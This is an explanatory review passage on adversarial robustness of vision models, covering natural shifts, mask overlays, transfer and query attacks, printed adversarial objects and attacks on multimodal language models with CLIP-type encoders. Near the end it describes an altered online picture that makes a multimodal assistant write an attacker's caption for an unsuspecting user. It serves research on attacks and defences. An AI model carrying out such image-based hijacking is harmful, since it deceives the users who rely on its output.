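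Adversarial training did help with some natural changes. Taori and colleagues also tested classifiers on short runs of video frames that look alike to people, counting a classifier as right only if it classified every frame correctly. Adversarially trained models lay 6.7 points above the curve on one video set and 4.9 on another. But their clean accuracy was low, and among ResNet-50s, the adversarially trained versions still did worse than ordinary ones, by 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained model beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points.

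The correlations are averages over many artificial changes, some of which predict accuracy on new photographs better than others. Taori and colleagues found that altered brightness and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) likewise reports that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. Even so, models trained on blurred or brightened pictures did not do substantially better on new photographs.

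Ordinary image edits also affect newer models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. They found that the models' internal representations of an image were generally not robust to these edits, and that classifiers built on those representations lost accuracy. In this case the artificial test did predict the loss of accuracy, perhaps because the test and the application involved the same kinds of edit.

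### Visible changes that keep the meaning

A person can recognise a fox through a patterned overlay, so a change need not be small to leave the category intact. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models on six kinds of change with no limit on size: random shifts in colour and contrast, two families of geometric masks, pasted objects, ImageNet-C's corruptions and ImageNet-R's renditions. The first family of masks imitates the overlays in the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A mask m with opacity a turns a picture x into

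(1 − a)x + am

At this family's strongest setting, a is 140/255, so a colour value can change by up to that amount, which is 35 times the usual ℓ∞ budget.

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified pictures that a change turns into errors. It was close to 50% for a ResNet-50 and 10.3% for the largest DINOv2 model, the best of the 36. On average, ten times as much training data went with a rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many weights with a rate 13.4 points lower. But large models usually train on large datasets, so these figures partly count the same improvement twice. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, they got

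success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 log₁₀(weights)

with the rate in percent. The training sets ranged from 1.2 million pictures to 22 billion, a factor of about 18,000. By this formula, that whole range is worth two points. Going from the smallest network to the largest is worth about 27.

The formula describes 36 existing models that also differ in design, resolution and training, so it does not predict the effect of enlarging one of them. Data quality may matter more than quantity. DINOv2, trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures, slightly outperformed SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many.

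Zimmerli and colleagues then checked that people could still read the masked pictures. Six people, with no time limit, sorted 25 photographs at each of four mask opacities, from zero to 128/255, into ten easily distinguished categories. Their average accuracy was above 93% at every opacity, while the best of the five models reached about 87% at the highest. With 150 answers per opacity, the margin of error for the human score is at least four points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. The models also chose among only these ten categories. The test did not cover finer distinctions, such as those between dog breeds.

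An ordinary ResNet-50 did badly even with a faint mask. After further training with masks on half the pictures, it came close to human accuracy. The improvement extended to masks of other shapes and sizes, but not to masks in new colours.

Most of these changes are not attacks in the usual sense, because no program searched for the mask or colour shift most likely to fool the model on a given picture. The 10.3% success rate against the best model is therefore what someone could achieve with little effort. An attacker who tried many masks on each picture and kept the most effective one would do better.

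### Attackers without the weights

Someone attacking a commercial service usually cannot compute its gradients. They can instead alter an image to fool a substitute network, whose weights they have, and hope that the image also fools the target. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested how the choice of substitute affects the success of such attacks. They used four small architectures as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs within an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on the altered photographs.

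| Substitute | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained targets have lower clean accuracy, so the fair comparison is down each column. In both columns, adversarially trained substitutes produced stronger attacks, with a difference of 35 points against adversarially trained targets. Awad and colleagues warn that publishing robust models may give attackers better tools.

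The lowest figure could also arise because some of the altered photographs may no longer clearly show the original object. Gaziv and colleagues found that changes made with a robust network can alter what people see at an ℓ2 budget of 30, and a change of 16/255 in every colour value has an ℓ2 norm of 24. The substitutes here had a different kind of adversarial training, so the share of such photographs could be small. Showing the 2,000 pictures to people would reveal how large it is.

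The attack follows a map produced by Integrated Gradients, an explanation method, instead of the plain gradient. The map is computed in 20 steps from a black baseline. Awad and colleagues attribute the attack's success across architectures to the axiom of implementation invariance. But that axiom applies only to networks with identical outputs, and separately trained networks have different outputs, so the axiom cannot explain the attack's success.

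The other option is to query the target and learn from its answers. If the service returns probabilities, an attacker can estimate the gradient of the loss L for colour value i from two queries:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

where h is a small step and eᵢ changes only that value. For a whole ImageNet picture this takes 301,056 queries, and a 20-step attack would take six million. Practical methods, such as AutoAttack's Square Attack, avoid estimating the full gradient. If the service returns only its top answer, the attacker can start from a picture that is already misclassified and move it towards the original for as long as the answer stays wrong.

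Results from such studies are hard to compare. The same success rate is more serious after 1,000 queries than after 100,000, because a service can detect repeated queries or charge for them. Transfer attacks need no queries, but their success depends on how closely the substitute model resembles the target. All the networks in the experiment by Awad and colleagues had learned ImageNet's categories, but a real attacker may know neither the target's categories nor its training data.

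Researchers use the term "black-box attack" differently. Awad and colleagues use it for an attacker who has a substitute model and never queries the target. Zimmerli and colleagues use it for changes that mostly involve no search. In one "black-box" test from Malik and colleagues' study of multimodal models, described below, the attacker knows the network's weights and lacks only the random noise that the defender will add.

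### Printed objects

An altered image file reaches the classifier exactly as the attacker made it, but printing, lighting and photographing a physical object can each destroy a carefully tuned pattern. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues simulated many viewpoints, distances, lighting conditions and printing errors, and searched for a surface pattern that worked on average across all of them. Researchers later used this technique, called expectation over transformation, to break randomised defences.

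"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" used Expectation Over Transformation to make a 3D-printed turtle that an ImageNet classifier classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints. The classifier recognised a control turtle with a normal pattern, so printing and photography alone did not cause the errors. Because all 100 photographs show the same object, they measure how the attack depends on viewpoint but not how often it would work on other objects.

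Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, limited the area of the change instead of its strength. They optimised a round sticker over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. When they placed the sticker on a table next to a banana, a classifier labelled the scene "toaster". Because a classifier could reasonably choose a conspicuous toaster over a banana, they also tested an ordinary picture of a toaster at the same size, which was much less effective. However, ImageNet allows only one label per photograph, and a system that listed every object in view could identify the banana and still be wrong about the sticker.

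In both experiments, the attacker had the weights of at least one network, and no working product had to make a decision. A robot or car would capture an object in many successive frames and might combine them with readings from other sensors.

### Systems that contain a robust encoder

Many multimodal language models receive pictures through an encoder, often CLIP, which is a network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. An attack on the picture can pass through the encoder and change the text the model writes. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested whether a more robust encoder protects the whole system. They put different encoders into LLaVA, an open multimodal model, and attacked it with full access on 500 pictures from each dataset. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions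 about pictures. The stronger attack tries several correct answers as targets and repeats the hardest cases at higher numerical precision.

| Encoder | No attack | One attack, 8/255 | Stronger attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE, CLIP made robust while staying close to the original | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 36.6% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
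| AdvXL, web-scale training, then ImageNet | 45.8% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| AdvXL without the ImageNet stage | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |

A robust encoder protects the system, but ImageNet training contributes little to that protection and may reduce it. The version of AdvXL in the fourth row has the highest published robust accuracy on ImageNet, 71.0%, but a smaller version that skipped the ImageNet stage did better on every measure here. Two versions of equal size, one with the ImageNet stage and one without, differ most on questions about writing in pictures. The version with the ImageNet stage answered 21.0% of these correctly without an attack and 8.1% under the stronger attack, compared with 42.3% and 17.8% for the version without it. Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories rarely requires reading, so a network trained for that task can lose the ability to read with little effect on its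 accuracy.

Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on pictures paired with text is the critical factor, and that size is not enough. Their evidence does not establish the claim about size, because the encoders trained only on ImageNet were also much smaller and saw far fewer pictures, and the comparison included no web-scale encoder trained without captions.

Robustness measured on ImageNet can also overstate robustness on other pictures. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) reports that TeCoA, a robust version of CLIP, had 61.7% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 2/255, but averaged 43.3% over 14 datasets. Without an attack, ordinary CLIP scored nearly the same on both, at 74.9% and 73.1%. The paper's own method narrowed the gap under attack, with 64.1% on ImageNet and 52.0% on average.

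Malik and colleagues extended adversarial training to the language model inside the multimodal system. With the robust encoder from the table's last row, training the language model on attacked pictures raised accuracy under the stronger attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and lowered accuracy without an attack from 51.9% to 49.4%. With ordinary CLIP, the same training lowered accuracy without an attack from 54.5% to 36.5% and left accuracy under the stronger attack at zero. The robust systems also produced less toxic text when an attacker altered a picture to provoke it, although nobody had trained them for that.

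Adding random noise to each picture brought the system with ordinary CLIP surprisingly close to the robust models in performance under attack. The protection held against an attack that averaged over the noise. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that it does not extend to attackers who adapt fully to the defence, and the history of randomised defences on ImageNet supports this.

### Whether small changes are a realistic threat

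Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most work on small perturbations assumes an attacker who needs a picture that looks identical to a particular original, and that few real attackers do. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, cover part of it, or choose another picture.

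An attacker who can choose the input can also look for an unaltered photograph that the classifier already gets wrong. AdvXL has a clean accuracy of 83.9%, so it misclassifies about one in six unaltered validation photographs. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so it can make a classifier more vulnerable to this attacker.

Defenders of small-norm tests regard them as a minimum. If an attacker may make any change from a set B, and A is a smaller set contained in B, then

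robust accuracy against B ≤ robust accuracy against A

A classifier that fails when a photograph is changed by 4/255 also fails against an attacker who may make any change that leaves the object recognisable, because that attacker may make changes of that size too. People almost always still see the same object after such a small change, so experimenters do not have to check every picture. Different laboratories can also run the same test.

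The argument holds only for attackers who can make the small changes. A person with a sticker cannot adjust every colour value in the camera's picture, and a person without the weights may not find the right adjustment. A classifier with a robust accuracy of zero may be adequate against both. Passing the test is also weak evidence of robustness to larger changes, so it can only be a minimum requirement. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that training against norm-bounded changes can counter deliberate tampering with data but gives no similar protection against changes in lighting, weather or camera defects.

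Multimodal assistants have made one version of the small-change attacker more plausible than it was in 2018. An attacker could post an altered picture online to control what an assistant writes when an unsuspecting user gives it the picture. The picture has to look normal to the user. Malik and colleagues tested such an attack on 25 photographs, with three target captions for each. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, the system produced the attacker's caption nearly every time. The attack needed the system's weights and 10,000 steps per picture, so it shows a danger for open models more clearly than for closed ones.

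Evidence about what attackers actually do is scarce. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, examined phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector that compares the appearance of web pages. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as blurring, cropping or covering a company's logo. These are more like the masks of Zimmerli and colleagues than like PGD. The detector was not an ImageNet classifier, and the pages come from one kind of crime, in which a visibly odd logo does little to hinder the attack. Investigators are also less likely to notice subtle attacks, so the absence of such attacks from this sample is weak evidence that nobody attempts them.
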